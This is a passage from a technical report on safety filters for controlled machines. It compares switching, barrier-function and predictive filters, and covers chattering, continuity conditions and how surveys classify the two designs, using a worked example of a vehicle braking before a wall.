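At s = x2, when the simulated vehicle stops, the condition is the familiar limit u ≤ γh/(2·x2) - 1. The condition must also hold at every other s, and at some of them it is stricter. At (-1, 1) with γ = 1, the combined conditions permit only full braking, whereas the explicit barrier permitted any u up to -0.5. At s = 0 the condition is x2 ≤ γ·(-x1), a speed limit that the current action cannot affect. The state (-1, 1.2) breaks this limit when γ = 1, so the program has no solution there, although the vehicle could easily stop. With γ = 4 the filter permits u up to about 0.9 at (-1, 1), close to the explicit barrier's limit of +1. A γ chosen for an explicit barrier may therefore not suit the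 simulated one.

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) does not need the small known region. It builds on a proof that the worst point on the future trajectory of any control law defines a valid barrier. A finite simulation is enough if it always includes the worst point, as it does for a law that brings the machine to a safe stop in a known time.

They also identify an error that comes from simulating in time steps. Suppose a vehicle has a velocity of 0.8 and the simulation uses steps of 0.5 units of time. The vehicle really stops at time 0.8, but its simulated position is closest to the wall at time 1.0. If the simulated margin there is zero, the filter uses s = 1.0 in its condition and permits u = -0.8 when the vehicle needs full braking. Knoedler and colleagues make the error much smaller by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points and finding the worst point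 on the curve.

### Planning a way back

The predictive filter does not commit to one backup law. At every update it plans a sequence of N actions, u0 to u(N-1), that solves

minimise |u0 - up|

subject to four requirements:

- The planned trajectory starts at the machine's current state and follows the model.
- Every action is within the limits of the hardware.
- Every planned state before the last is in the constraint set.
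- The last state is in the terminal region, a set the designer already knows to be control invariant and free of violations.

The machine carries out only u0, and the filter makes a new plan at the next update. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter outputs that action unchanged. The machine must be able to reach the terminal region, but it never has to enter it.

The filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan exists at one update, one also exists at every later update. Without this property, the filter could approve an action and then have no plan at the next update. The proof follows the one for the simulation-based filter, with the plan in place of the simulated backup run. If the model is accurate, the actions u1 to u(N-1) still lead safely to the terminal region after the machine has carried out u0. Because that region is control invariant,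 some further action keeps the machine in it and completes a new plan of N actions. The same argument applies at each later update.

In the wall example, let the terminal region be the small known set from earlier, in which the vehicle has stopped or is moving away from the wall. At (-1, 1), with ten updates a second, the vehicle needs ten full braking steps to stop. A filter with N = 10 has to brake fully at once. With N = 11, it can permit u = 0 on the first step, and with N = 12 it can permit full throttle, because eleven braking steps can still follow. A longer horizon changes nothing at this state.

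Didier and Zeilinger (2024) point out in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* that a predictive filter's optimiser is free to choose every action in the plan. The filter can therefore accept actions that a filter with a fixed backup law rejects. With a long enough horizon, it could let the car at the junction drive across ahead of the lorry.

This freedom increases computing time. The planning problem is generally nonlinear and may have several local solutions. Knoedler and colleagues say that computation typically grows with the cube of the horizon, while their own filter solves a quadratic program whose size does not depend on the horizon.

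The guarantee also depends on the model. A gust of wind can put the machine in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Practical versions therefore "soften" the state constraints, allowing violations but penalizing them heavily in the objective. Wabersich and colleagues note that with a high enough penalty, the filter violates the constraints only when it has to, but the machine is not guaranteed to return to the safe set. Didier and Zeilinger describe a version with that guarantee. It first computes the smallest violation that any plan must accept, then finds the action closest to the proposed one within that allowance, with slightly tightened constraints and a barrier function at the end of the plan. To avoid solving these two planning problems at each update, they train an approximation of the smallest-violation function in advance, so that the filter needs to plan only one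 step ahead.

### What "minimally invasive" means

Papers often call these filters "minimally invasive". For a barrier filter, this means only that it outputs the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy its condition at that instant.

The designer chooses the condition that the filter enforces. Suppose that at (-1, 1) the primary controller would apply two steps of full throttle and then full braking. The vehicle would stop safely, 0.06 units short of the wall, and the switching filter never intervenes. The barrier filter with γ = 1 changes the two throttle commands to -0.5 and -0.525, and the vehicle stops 0.41 units short. These are the smallest changes that satisfy the barrier filter's condition, but the plan was safe without them.

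These filters also minimise the correction only at the current instant. Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter that minimises the total deviation from the proposed actions over all future time. Nobody can build it in general, because it would need to know what the primary controller will propose later. They call barrier filters "myopic" because they minimise only the current deviation. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) use the same word in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, and add that such filters can intervene abruptly and fail later. They compute h by looking ahead over future trajectories, with γ built into the calculation, and then use it in an ordinary quadratic program. This h accounts for future danger, as the wall's h already does by including the whole stopping distance, but the filter still does not minimise future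 corrections.

A filter's total intervention also depends on how corrections are counted. In the run in the table, the primary controller always proposes +1, so each correction is 1 - u. Over time, the corrections add up to the elapsed time minus the gain in velocity. Any two filters that bring the vehicle to rest by the same time therefore make the same total correction, however they spread it. Over the first 1.5 units of time, the totals are 2.3 for the barrier filter and 2.4 for the switching filter. Squaring each correction before adding, which gives large corrections more weight, yields 3.6 for the barrier filter and 4.8 for the switching filter.

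Wabersich and colleagues compared total deviation on a simulated inverted pendulum. The primary controller applied maximum torque in alternating directions for six seconds, then tried to balance the pendulum. A simple switching filter and a predictive filter with a two-step horizon had the largest total deviations. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon and a switching filter built on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability had the largest safe sets and the smallest total deviations. On this task, the size of the safe set affected total deviation more than whether the filter switched controllers or modified the action.

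A filter can reduce its total intervention if it knows how the primary controller behaves. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network to estimate W(x), the smallest total of squared corrections that a filter will need from state x onwards. For a candidate action they compute

r = W(next state) - W(current state) + the squared correction now.

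If W is exact, r is zero for the best action and positive for any action that leads to more correction than necessary over time. The filter penalises values of r above a small tolerance, so to avoid a larger correction later, it may correct an action that satisfies the barrier condition now. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so errors in the network can cause unnecessary correction but can't make the filter unsafe.

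In simulations of a quadrotor flying around two spherical obstacles from 100 starting states not used in training, the filter cut the mean total of squared corrections by about half compared with an ordinary barrier filter. The result comes from one fixed environment, and the method assumes a fixed primary controller whose action depends only on the state. Neither a human pilot nor a controller that is still learning fits that assumption.

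Staying close to the proposed action is only a proxy for doing the task well. *FAITH* (2026) points out that minimising the deviation at each instant does not optimise task performance, so a controller designed without the filter may perform poorly once the filter is added. This is consistent with Hsu and colleagues' result that a perfect filter does not reduce performance, because they optimise the controller with the filter already in place.

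### Learned controllers with several good options

A quadratic program needs equations that are often unavailable for a learned controller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot filter that instead learns a function Q(s, a), which scores how safe action a is in situation s. Its basic version switches to the action with the highest score, which makes the robot jitter and ignores the task. The modified version samples up to 200 candidate actions, including random variations on the proposed action, and outputs the candidate closest to the proposed action whose score exceeds a threshold. If no candidate exceeds the threshold, it uses a learned safe action. The filter can miss a closer safe action that it did not sample, and its safety depends on the accuracy of the learned score.

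Closeness is harder to define when the controller has several distinct plans. A driver approaching an obstacle may be equally willing to pass on the left or the right. If the chosen route is blocked, the safe trajectory closest to that route may be one that stops in front of the blockage.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, show this in a parking simulation. Their controller proposes a weighted trajectory to each of four parking spaces, and they describe the proposals as a mixture of four bell-shaped probability distributions over trajectories. The filter then looks for the most probable trajectory under the whole mixture that obeys the vehicle's dynamics and avoids the obstacles. If the highest-weighted trajectory becomes impossible, the filter can select another without an explicit switching rule.

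They compared this filter with one that stays close to the highest-weighted trajectory, and with one that filters all four trajectories separately and carries out the best result. In 50 scenarios a wall blocked the initially favoured routes, and in another 50 those routes were open. The table gives the number of runs that reached a parking space, for planning horizons of 1 and 2 seconds.

| Filter | Blocked, 1 s | Blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
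|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the top trajectory | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Four trajectories filtered separately | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Most probable under the mixture | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

None of the three filters allowed a collision, but the first two often left the car standing. With the longer horizon and open routes, staying close to the top trajectory worked in every run, so the usual notion of closeness is adequate when the favoured plan is feasible and the horizon is long enough. Jun and Joa's filter has no terminal region and therefore no guarantee of recursive feasibility, so the evidence that it avoids collisions is limited to these 100 scenarios.

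## When the control signal chatters and when it is smooth

In the wall example, the switching filter eventually alternated between two updates of full throttle and two of full braking for as long as the primary controller proposed throttle. Chattering generally starts when the primary controller drives the machine towards the edge of the safe set, the filter pushes it back, and the next proposal drives it towards the edge again. Because the filter chooses again at every update, the action can reverse about as fast as the computer updates it.

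Optimal backup controllers tend to make these reversals violent. The Hamilton-Jacobi method picks the action that raises the safety value V fastest. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the method commands the hardware's full effort in one direction or the other. According to *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, these full-effort actions and the sudden switching together produce jittery motion.

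Constant reversals wear out motors and gears. They can also undermine the safety proof, as *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains. The proof relies on a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error, which engineers estimate from recordings of how the machine responds to test commands. If the test commands changed slowly, the recordings do not show how the machine responds to fast reversals, which may make a robot arm flex or a motor lag behind its command. The model's error can then exceed the bound, so the proof no longer applies and the machine may break a safety rule.

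### Conditions for a continuous action

Whether a minimally modifying filter produces a smooth control signal depends on the constraints, though such filters have a reputation for smoothness. The same Hamilton-Jacobi paper describes the barrier filter's quadratic program as a "smooth blending" of the two controllers.

The property that control theorists usually want is Lipschitz continuity. An action u(x) is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

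|u(x) - u(y)| ≤ L·|x - y|

for any two states x and y. It is locally Lipschitz if every state has a neighbourhood in which some L works. A small error in measuring the state then causes only a proportionally small change in the action. The property also ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for a short time. The standard safety theorem for barrier filters assumes a Lipschitz action.

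Morris, Powell and Ames studied the question for quadratic programs in 2015, in *Continuity and smoothness properties of nonlinear optimization-based feedback controllers*. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, collect the later results. A constraint a·u + b ≥ 0 is active if the filter's output satisfies it with nothing to spare. For constraints that vary smoothly with the state, the main results are:

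- If the vectors a of the active constraints are linearly independent, the action is locally Lipschitz.
- If some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), the action is continuous. It is also locally Lipschitz if it is a single number, but otherwise it may not be.
- If neither condition holds, the action can jump from one value to another, and it can even be unbounded.

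With a single barrier constraint and no hardware limits, the first condition requires only that a is not zero when the constraint is active.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On the edge of the safe set in the wall example, full braking is the only permitted action for a moving vehicle, so Slater's condition fails, but the filter's output still varies continuously there. A jump in the control signal does not always lead to an accident. Mestres and colleagues describe a class of discontinuous controllers that keep a machine inside a convex set.

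### Where continuity fails

In the wall example, a = -2·x2, so the action loses its influence on h as the vehicle slows to a stop. This is harmless away from the wall because the barrier limit, u ≤ γh/(2·x2) - 1, rises without bound as x2 falls to zero, so the filter stops intervening before a vanishes.

The exception is the state (0, 0), where the vehicle is stationary and touching the wall. With γ = 1 and a velocity of 0.01, the limit is about +1 at 0.02 units from the wall and -1 at 0.00005 units. At a tenth of that velocity, the limit goes from +1 to -1 over about a tenth of the distance. Pairs of states with opposite outputs therefore exist arbitrarily close to (0, 0), so the action is discontinuous there.

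The filter is already very sensitive to measurement error before it reaches that point. An error e in the measured position shifts the limit by γe/x2, so at a velocity x2 of 0.01, an error of 0.001 changes the action by 0.1.

Continuity can also fail when several constraints meet. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give an example in which the action has two components, the state is a single number x, and the proposed action is (-2, 0). The constraints are

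u1 ≤ 1 and u1 + x·u2 ≥ 1 + x.

When x is nonzero, the boundaries of the two constraints cross at (1, 1). If x is slightly positive, the permitted actions form a thin wedge above that point, and the one closest to the proposal is (1, 1). If x is slightly negative, the wedge lies below the point, and the closest permitted action is near (1, 0). The second component therefore jumps by about 1 as x passes through zero. At x = 0 the constraints become u1 ≤ 1 and u1 ≥ 1, so no action satisfies both strictly.

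Another of their examples satisfies Slater's condition and still fails to be Lipschitz. The proposed action is (0, 0), the state is a pair of numbers p and q, and the constraints are

u1 ≥ 1 and u1 + p·u2 ≥ 1 + q.

For positive p and q between 0 and p²/2, the filter outputs (1, q/p). As q rises from 0 to p²/2, the second component rises from 0 to p/2, so it changes 1/p times as much as q. This ratio grows without bound as p approaches zero. The action never jumps, but when p is small, a tiny measurement error can change it by a much larger amount.

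Several repairs exist, and each has a drawback. Slack variables let the filter violate a constraint in return for a penalty, which makes the constraints linearly independent. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that slack variables may compromise the safety guarantee.

Agrawal and colleagues instead start from a known safe action that varies smoothly with the state. They draw the largest ball around it that breaks no constraint, and the filter outputs the point in the ball closest to the proposal. They prove this output is Lipschitz regardless of how the constraints intersect, and a short formula computes it. But the designer has to find the safe action first, and the ball leaves out many permitted actions. Suppose the only constraint is u1 ≤ 1 and the known safe action is (0, 0). The ball then has radius 1, and the filter changes a permitted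 proposal of (0, 5) to (0, 1).

Another option is to merge the constraints into a single h, equal to the smallest of the separate margins. Where two margins tie, this h has a crease and no gradient. Kamaldar (2026), in *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions*, discusses the usual substitute,

h_τ = -τ·ln(e^(-h1/τ) + e^(-h2/τ) + ...),

which rounds off the crease. Where two margins both equal m, and there are no others, the formula gives m - τ·ln 2. With τ = 0.1, the filter therefore gives up about 0.07 of margin at the corner. A smaller τ wastes less but causes numerical trouble.

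### Continuous actions with kinks

A Lipschitz action is continuous, but its rate of change can still jump. In the wall example with γ = 1 and a start from rest at 1.75 units, the action is constant until the filter first intervenes, then starts falling at about 5 units per unit of time.

Mestres and colleagues' conditions for a differentiable action do not hold at the moment a barrier filter begins to intervene. Besides linear independence, the conditions require every active constraint to affect the output. At that moment, the proposed action lies exactly on the boundary of the permitted actions, so the constraint is active but does not yet change the action.

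Kinks in the filter's output matter when another controller has to follow it. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, simulated a robot in which the filter set a target velocity and an inner controller computed the acceleration needed to reach it. If the filter's output is differentiable, the inner controller can calculate how fast the target velocity is changing and add that acceleration to its command. With this term, the robot followed the target closely at a feedback gain of 1. Without it, the robot needed much larger gains for comparable tracking, and larger gains amplify disturbances.

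### Continuous-time designs on a real computer

The barrier condition assumes continuous updates, but a computer holds each action until the next update. The action may therefore change abruptly, as *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out. The paper presents a filter that guarantees Lipschitz continuity, but the action still isn't fully smooth because the computer updates it in steps.

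The wall example shows how much the update rate can matter. Here γ = 1, the primary controller always proposes +1, and the vehicle starts 0.03 units from the wall with a velocity of 0.02. With continuous updates, its velocity would rise to about 0.028 and then fall toward zero, and the vehicle would never touch the wall. The table shows what happens with ten updates a second.

| Update | x1 | x2 | Output |
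|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.0300 | 0.020 | +0.49 |
| 1 | -0.0256 | 0.069 | -0.66 |
| 2 | -0.0220 | 0.003 | +1.00 |
| 3 | -0.0167 | 0.103 | -0.89 |
| 4 | -0.0109 | 0.014 | -0.21 |
| 5 | -0.0106 | -0.008 | +1.00 |
| 6 | -0.0064 | 0.092 | -0.98 |
| 7 | -0.0020 | -0.005 | +1.00 |
| 8 | +0.0025 | 0.095 | collision |

The minimally modifying filter chatters almost as badly as the switching filter did, and it also lets the vehicle hit the wall.

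The control signal chatters because the filter is more sensitive to velocity errors at low velocity. Close to the wall, in a steady approach, a small error in the velocity x2 changes the output by about 1/x2 times as much in the opposite direction. After a time step of 0.1, the error is therefore about 1 - 0.1/x2 times its previous size. Below a velocity of 0.05, this factor is less than -1, so each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Updating 100 times a second lowers the threshold to 0.005 but does not remove it.

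The discrete-time condition, which tests h at the next update, works much better here. With c = 0.1, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step, and the first four outputs from the same start are 0.13, -0.08, -0.01 and -0.03. Since h never falls to zero, the vehicle never reaches the wall.

### Why predictive filters chatter

A predictive filter already works in discrete time, but its usual objective, |u0 - up|, penalizes only the first correction. The filter therefore passes the proposal as long as any safe plan can follow it, then corrects sharply near the edge of the safe region. Once the machine has moved back a little, the proposal passes again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this chattering in simulation even with a very accurate model.

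They reduce chattering by counting the corrections over the first M steps of the plan. If π is the primary controller, the filter minimises

w0·|π(x0) - u0|² + w1·|π(x1) - u1|² + ... + w(M-1)·|π(x(M-1)) - u(M-1)|².

The filter predicts what the primary controller will propose by simulating it for M steps from the current state, without corrections. The weights w can shrink for later steps, where the prediction is less reliable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used powers of 0.85. The formula gives the usual objective when M = 1. The constraints stay the same, so the proof that a safe plan always exists still holds.

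In the wall example, the vehicle starts at (-1, 1), with a plan of 20 steps, M = 20 and equal weights. The one-step filter lets the vehicle accelerate for two updates and soon has to brake fully. The multi-step plan brakes at a constant 0.5 and stops at the wall, because squaring the corrections penalizes one large correction more than several small ones.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. Their measure of how fast the action changed was up to 73 per cent lower than with the one-step filter, and the overall size of the corrections was up to 25 per cent lower. They also reduced chattering on a real drone.

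Solving the problem took about 7, 22 and 60 per cent longer for M = 2, 5 and 10. The filter also intervenes more often, because it starts earlier. It also needs the primary controller's outputs for hypothetical states, which are impossible to obtain if the controller is a human operator.

A simpler alternative is to penalize changes in the action. This also reduced chattering in the simulations, and it does not require predicting the primary controller's proposals. But it alters rapid commands even when they are safe, and it increased solving time by 45 per cent.

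### Remedies for a switching filter

Latching reduces chattering only if the release condition is strict enough. In the wall example, releasing the latch as soon as the vehicle stopped led back to the original loop.

Hysteresis uses two thresholds, one for engaging the backup and a higher one for releasing it. Suppose the backup takes over at h = 0.1 and hands back control at h = 0.5. The backup stops the vehicle 0.05 units from the wall and then reverses it to 0.25 units, where the primary controller takes over. The primary applies full throttle, but the vehicle rolls back to 0.45 units before it changes direction. If we ignore the length of the updates, the cycle takes about 2.5 units of time, compared with 0.4 for the original loop.

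The vehicle now swings through 0.4 units instead of shaking in place. The cycle length is four times the square root of the gap between the thresholds, so doubling the length requires quadrupling the gap. Hysteresis can also lock the primary controller out. If the backup held the vehicle still after stopping it, h would stay at 0.1 and never reach the release threshold.

A minimum dwell time keeps each controller in charge for at least a set period. This is as safe as latching when the backup is in charge, but it is dangerous when the primary controller is, unless the margin covers everything that controller could do in the period. Full throttle for a time T from velocity x2 lowers h by 4·x2·T + 2·T², which is 2.5 when T = 0.5 and x2 = 1. At that velocity the vehicle can stop in 0.5 units, but the filter could hand control to the primary controller only when the vehicle is at least 1.75 units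 from the wall.

Designers can also replace the switch with a gradual transition. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, blend the two actions in a filter that limits how far a quadrotor tilts. If ub is the backup's action, the output is

u = (1 - λ)·up + λ·ub.

The weight λ on the backup's action is 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at or before the edge. On the edge the backup has full control, so by Nagumo's theorem the machine stays in the set. The hardware limits apply to each motor separately, so if both actions are within them, the blend is too.

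The drawback is that the filter also alters safe proposals, because λ depends only on the state. Suppose λ rises linearly from 0 at h = 0.5 to 1 at h = 0. A vehicle at rest 0.125 units from the wall has h = 0.25, so λ is 0.5. If the primary controller proposes full throttle, the blend with full braking is zero and the vehicle stays where it is, without chattering. But if the controller proposes standing still, which is safe, the filter outputs -0.5 and pushes the vehicle backwards.

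### Smooth formulas for barrier filters

Barrier filters have a different problem, the kink where intervention begins. Smaili and Berkane credit Cohen and colleagues (2023) with using the implicit function theorem to characterise smooth barrier filters. These replace the sharp onset of the correction with a gradual one. Let s = a·up + b, the amount by which the proposal satisfies the barrier condition. One simple smooth law is

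u = up + a·(√(s² + σ|a|²) - s)/(2|a|²),

where σ is a small positive number. As σ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary barrier filter. For any positive σ, a·u + b equals half of s + √(s² + σ|a|²), which is positive wherever a is not zero, so the output satisfies the barrier condition.

The drawback is that the correction never quite reaches zero. At (-1, 1) in the wall example, with γ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the law changes a proposal of +1 to -0.54, where the ordinary filter gives -0.5. It also changes a proposal of -0.6, which already satisfies the condition, to about -0.80. On the edge of the safe set, it requires slightly more than full braking. Clipping the output at the hardware limit would reintroduce a kink.

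Smaili and Berkane's own filter leaves the proposal alone when the machine is far from the edge. Its formula in the numerically stable version is

u = up - φ1(h)·φ2(s)·a·s/|a|².

Each φ is a smooth function that equals 1 when its argument is zero or negative and falls to 0 at a chosen threshold. If the proposal violates the barrier condition, the filter makes the full correction on the edge and only part of the correction farther inside.

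The partial correction weakens the guarantee. Substituting the output into the barrier condition gives

a·u + b = s·(1 - φ1·φ2).

If s is negative, the formula gives a negative value everywhere inside the set, where φ1 is less than 1. This contradicts the paper's proof of Proposition 10, that the set is asymptotically stable, because the proof assumes that the barrier condition holds throughout the set. For example, at (-1, 1) with γ = 1, if φ1 reaches zero at h = 2, the filter changes a proposal of +1 to +0.25, but the barrier condition permits at most -0.5.

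The machine still cannot leave the set if updates are continuous, because the filter makes the full correction at the edge of the set. But a real computer updates at intervals, so the machine can cross the edge between two updates. The proof also assumes that a is never zero inside the set and that the hardware has no limits. The wall example breaks both assumptions.

### Faults that remain when the action is smooth

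Smaili and Berkane cite several analyses which found that barrier filters can also create unwanted equilibria, states in which the machine stops before reaching its goal. Some of these equilibria are stable, so the machine returns to them after a small push.

Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and heads straight for a goal on the far side of a wide, flat obstacle. The barrier filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. The rest slides the robot along the face until it is directly opposite the goal, where the filter removes all of the proposed velocity. The action varies continuously throughout, but the robot is stuck. If it drifts sideways, the primary controller brings it back. With a round obstacle, a small push to one side is enough to send the robot around it.

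A machine whose actions are smooth can still enter a limit cycle, a repeating motion that never settles, like the slow swing that hysteresis caused in front of the wall. Mestres, Chen and Dall'Anese analysed limit cycles under barrier filters in 2025.

A filter can also protect one part of the state while another part grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with a position p, a velocity v and a third quantity z. The action sets the rate of change of v, and z changes at the rate

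3p + v + k·z,

where k is a fixed number. The primary controller on its own stabilises all three. The safety rule is p ≥ 0, and the barrier filter enforces it by requiring u ≥ -5v - 6p.

With k = -1, the filtered system settles. With k = 1, p stays positive as intended, but z grows without bound. The filter keeps both p and 2p + v from becoming negative, so their sum, 3p + v, is also nonnegative. A positive z therefore grows at a rate of at least z, which is at least exponential growth. To bring z down, the primary controller would have to make p negative for a while, which the filter prevents.

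Choi and colleagues prove conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. Roughly, the part of the state that the barrier ignores must be controllable by pushes in the one direction that the barrier allows, and the filter must respond fast enough. They tested this on a simulated cart whose filter kept a pole within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary barrier filter let the cart drift away. Under the same barrier condition, a controller designed to stop the drift failed with γ = 2 but succeeded with γ = 10.

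Another remedy is to add a stability constraint to the quadratic program. When it conflicts with the barrier condition, designers usually relax the stability constraint, so the state may no longer stay bounded.

In the example with k = 1, a switching filter would do no better. If z starts larger than p, z grows exponentially under any controller that keeps p from becoming negative. The problem is that the safety rule doesn't limit z. If it did, these starting states would be outside the safe set, because no controller could satisfy both requirements.

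## How surveys classify the two designs

Surveys of runtime safety put switching filters and minimally modifying filters in one family, but the surveys don't all sort filters by the same property.

### Four cells

Hobbs and colleagues sort filters by whether the safe set is explicit or implicit, whether the filter uses gradients, and whether it latches. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, sort them by the kind of safe set and by whether they intervene through switching or optimisation, which gives four categories. The table shows applications in each category, taken from those that Hobbs and colleagues list.

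| | Explicit safe set | Implicit safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Lane keeping in cars. Needs an invariant set and a backup that never leaves it. | The F-16's ground collision avoidance. Needs a backup and a small known region. |
| Minimally modifying | The Robotarium. Needs a control invariant set. | Drones exploring unknown surroundings. Needs a differentiable backup and a small known region. |

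The Robotarium is a laboratory where anyone can upload code to control a swarm of small wheeled robots. The staff cannot verify every program, so a barrier filter prevents collisions while changing the users' commands as little as possible. In the planning model, the program sets each robot's velocity directly, which makes an explicit safe set easy to find.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the rows differ mostly in how the machine behaves and the columns in what the designer must supply. The columns are not sharply separate, because an explicit set is an implicit one whose simulated backup run is a single point, and a designer who finds a larger known region in advance can simulate for less time.

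Hobbs and colleagues also sort filters by whether they use gradients, which is less helpful. They associate gradients with barrier filters and methods without gradients with switching, but allow for exceptions. For example, a discrete-time barrier filter can work from the value of h at the next state alone, and a Hamilton-Jacobi switching filter can use the gradient of its value function to choose the backup action. They also write that gradient-based filters eliminate chattering because their output varies smoothly. In the wall example, however, a barrier filter updated ten times a second chattered until the vehicle hit the wall.

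Predictive filters don't fit naturally into any of the four cells. Dunlap and colleagues define the implicit cells by a backup law chosen in advance, but a predictive filter plans a new path back to safety at every update.

A table of alternatives also doesn't show that designers can combine them. Dunlap and colleagues propose four layers for a spacecraft. Plan A is the primary controller, and Plan B is an unlatched filter from any of the four cells. If Plan B is not enough, or an operator wants time to investigate a fault, Plan C latches a backup controller. In their docking problem, this backup can steer the spacecraft into an orbit around its target that takes no fuel to maintain. Plan D is a last resort to prevent the loss of the spacecraft. The same vehicle can therefore use a barrier filter for routine corrections and a hard switch for emergencies.

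### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues divide every filter into three parts. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe, the intervention scheme determines the output, and the fallback policy is the backup controller in this report's terminology. A monitor can evaluate a function such as h or predict a trajectory, which roughly matches the explicit and implicit columns. The intervention scheme can switch or optimise. Predictive filters fit this division easily, because the monitor checks whether a safe plan exists and the intervention scheme outputs the first action of the best one.

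The scheme leads to the universal theorem that covered both designs in the earlier analysis. Let Δ(x, u) be the monitor's score for action u in state x, with a score of zero or more meaning approval. Let π(x) be the backup's action and φ(x, u) the filter's output. The theorem has two conditions:

- If Δ(x, u) ≥ 0, then x breaks no rule, and the backup could keep the machine safe from every state that u might lead to.
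- If Δ(x, π(x)) ≥ 0, then Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every proposal u.

By the theorem, the machine stays safe under any primary controller if the monitor approves the backup's action in the starting state. Hsu and colleagues use this result to derive guarantees for several filters, including one for a robot in an unmapped building. That filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake to a stop within the space already known to be empty.

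As stated, the two conditions are not quite enough to prevent a collision. Suppose a very conservative monitor rejects every action, even braking, within one unit of the wall. It may still approve one throttle step at (-1.05, 1), which takes the vehicle to (-0.945, 1.1). The vehicle could still stop from there, but the monitor now rejects the backup's action too, so the second condition no longer restricts the output. If the filter passed full throttle from then on, it would meet both conditions and the vehicle would hit the wall.

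The gap closes if the theorem also requires either that the monitor approve the backup's action in every state an approved action can lead to, or that the filter output the backup's action whenever it has no approved action. The filters that Hsu and colleagues derive from the theorem all meet one of these requirements, so the flaw is in the theorem's general statement.

Their result for barrier filters also does not account for the error that builds up while the computer holds an action, as they acknowledge in a footnote. At ten updates a second, the result requires α(h) to be less than 10h when h is positive. The barrier filter that let the vehicle hit the wall used α(h) = h, well within that limit.

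### Does a barrier filter need a backup?

Hobbs et al. and Dunlap et al. say that a barrier filter with an explicit safe set needs no backup controller. Hsu et al. argue that every filter relies on one, at least implicitly. For a barrier filter, they take the backup to be the action that makes the barrier function h rise fastest, and the monitor's score to be the smaller of h and dh/dt + α(h).

In the wall example, dh/dt is -2·x2·(1 + u), so the implicit backup for an approaching vehicle is full braking, as in the switching filter. At (-1, 1) with γ = 1, full throttle scores -3 and full braking scores 1. The filter outputs -0.5, which scores exactly zero. This is less than full braking, but it keeps full braking available as a backup.

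The two positions are compatible. In ordinary operation, the barrier filter doesn't need a programmed backup controller. But proving that its quadratic program always has a solution requires a suitable action for every safe state, and a rule for choosing that action is a backup controller, even if nobody implements it.

Hsu and colleagues also note that the safety value V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a valid barrier function if it is continuously differentiable. A designer can then use V either to trigger a switch or as the h in a quadratic program. For the wall in continuous time, V is -x1 - x2²/2 while the vehicle approaches and -x1 otherwise. The two formulas agree in value and slope at x2 = 0, so V meets this condition. In other problems, V can fail to be differentiable at some states, such as those where swerving left or right is equally good. A switching filter can still compare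 values of V there, but an ordinary barrier filter has no gradient to use.

### Sorting by how the designer finds the safe set

Wabersich and colleagues organise their survey by method of obtaining the safe set, starting with a simple switching filter, followed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, barrier functions and predictive filters. They call the simple filter "often overly conservative" because its safe set is small, typically coming from a controller designed to work near a single operating point. A reachability filter can switch in the same way with the largest possible safe set, so the survey's order does not imply that the later methods replaced switching.

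Their survey also notes that an ideal switch in continuous time might change controllers infinitely often in a finite period, a mathematical problem known as Zeno behaviour. Keeping the backup in control for a short interval after each switch prevents this.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, adopt Hsu and colleagues' three-part scheme for the filter itself and also sort methods by how designers construct the safe set. They define a safety certificate as a function, like h or V, whose properties prove that such a set exists. They say that how to build the certificate depends largely on whether the designer has equations for the machine's motion and how many state variables the machine has.

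When the machine's equations are known and have few variables, numerical reachability gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set. Barrier functions can be much easier to construct if the equations have a suitable structure, although actuator limits complicate the design. Wang and colleagues recommend learned certificates for machines with many variables, and learning the safety value by reinforcement learning for machines available only as a black box.

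None of this advice determines how the filter should intervene. But Wang and colleagues illustrate switching with reachability filters and optimisation with barrier filters, so a reader could easily attribute an effect of the intervention to the certificate, or the reverse. A fair comparison of the two interventions would use the same certificate, V or h, for both.

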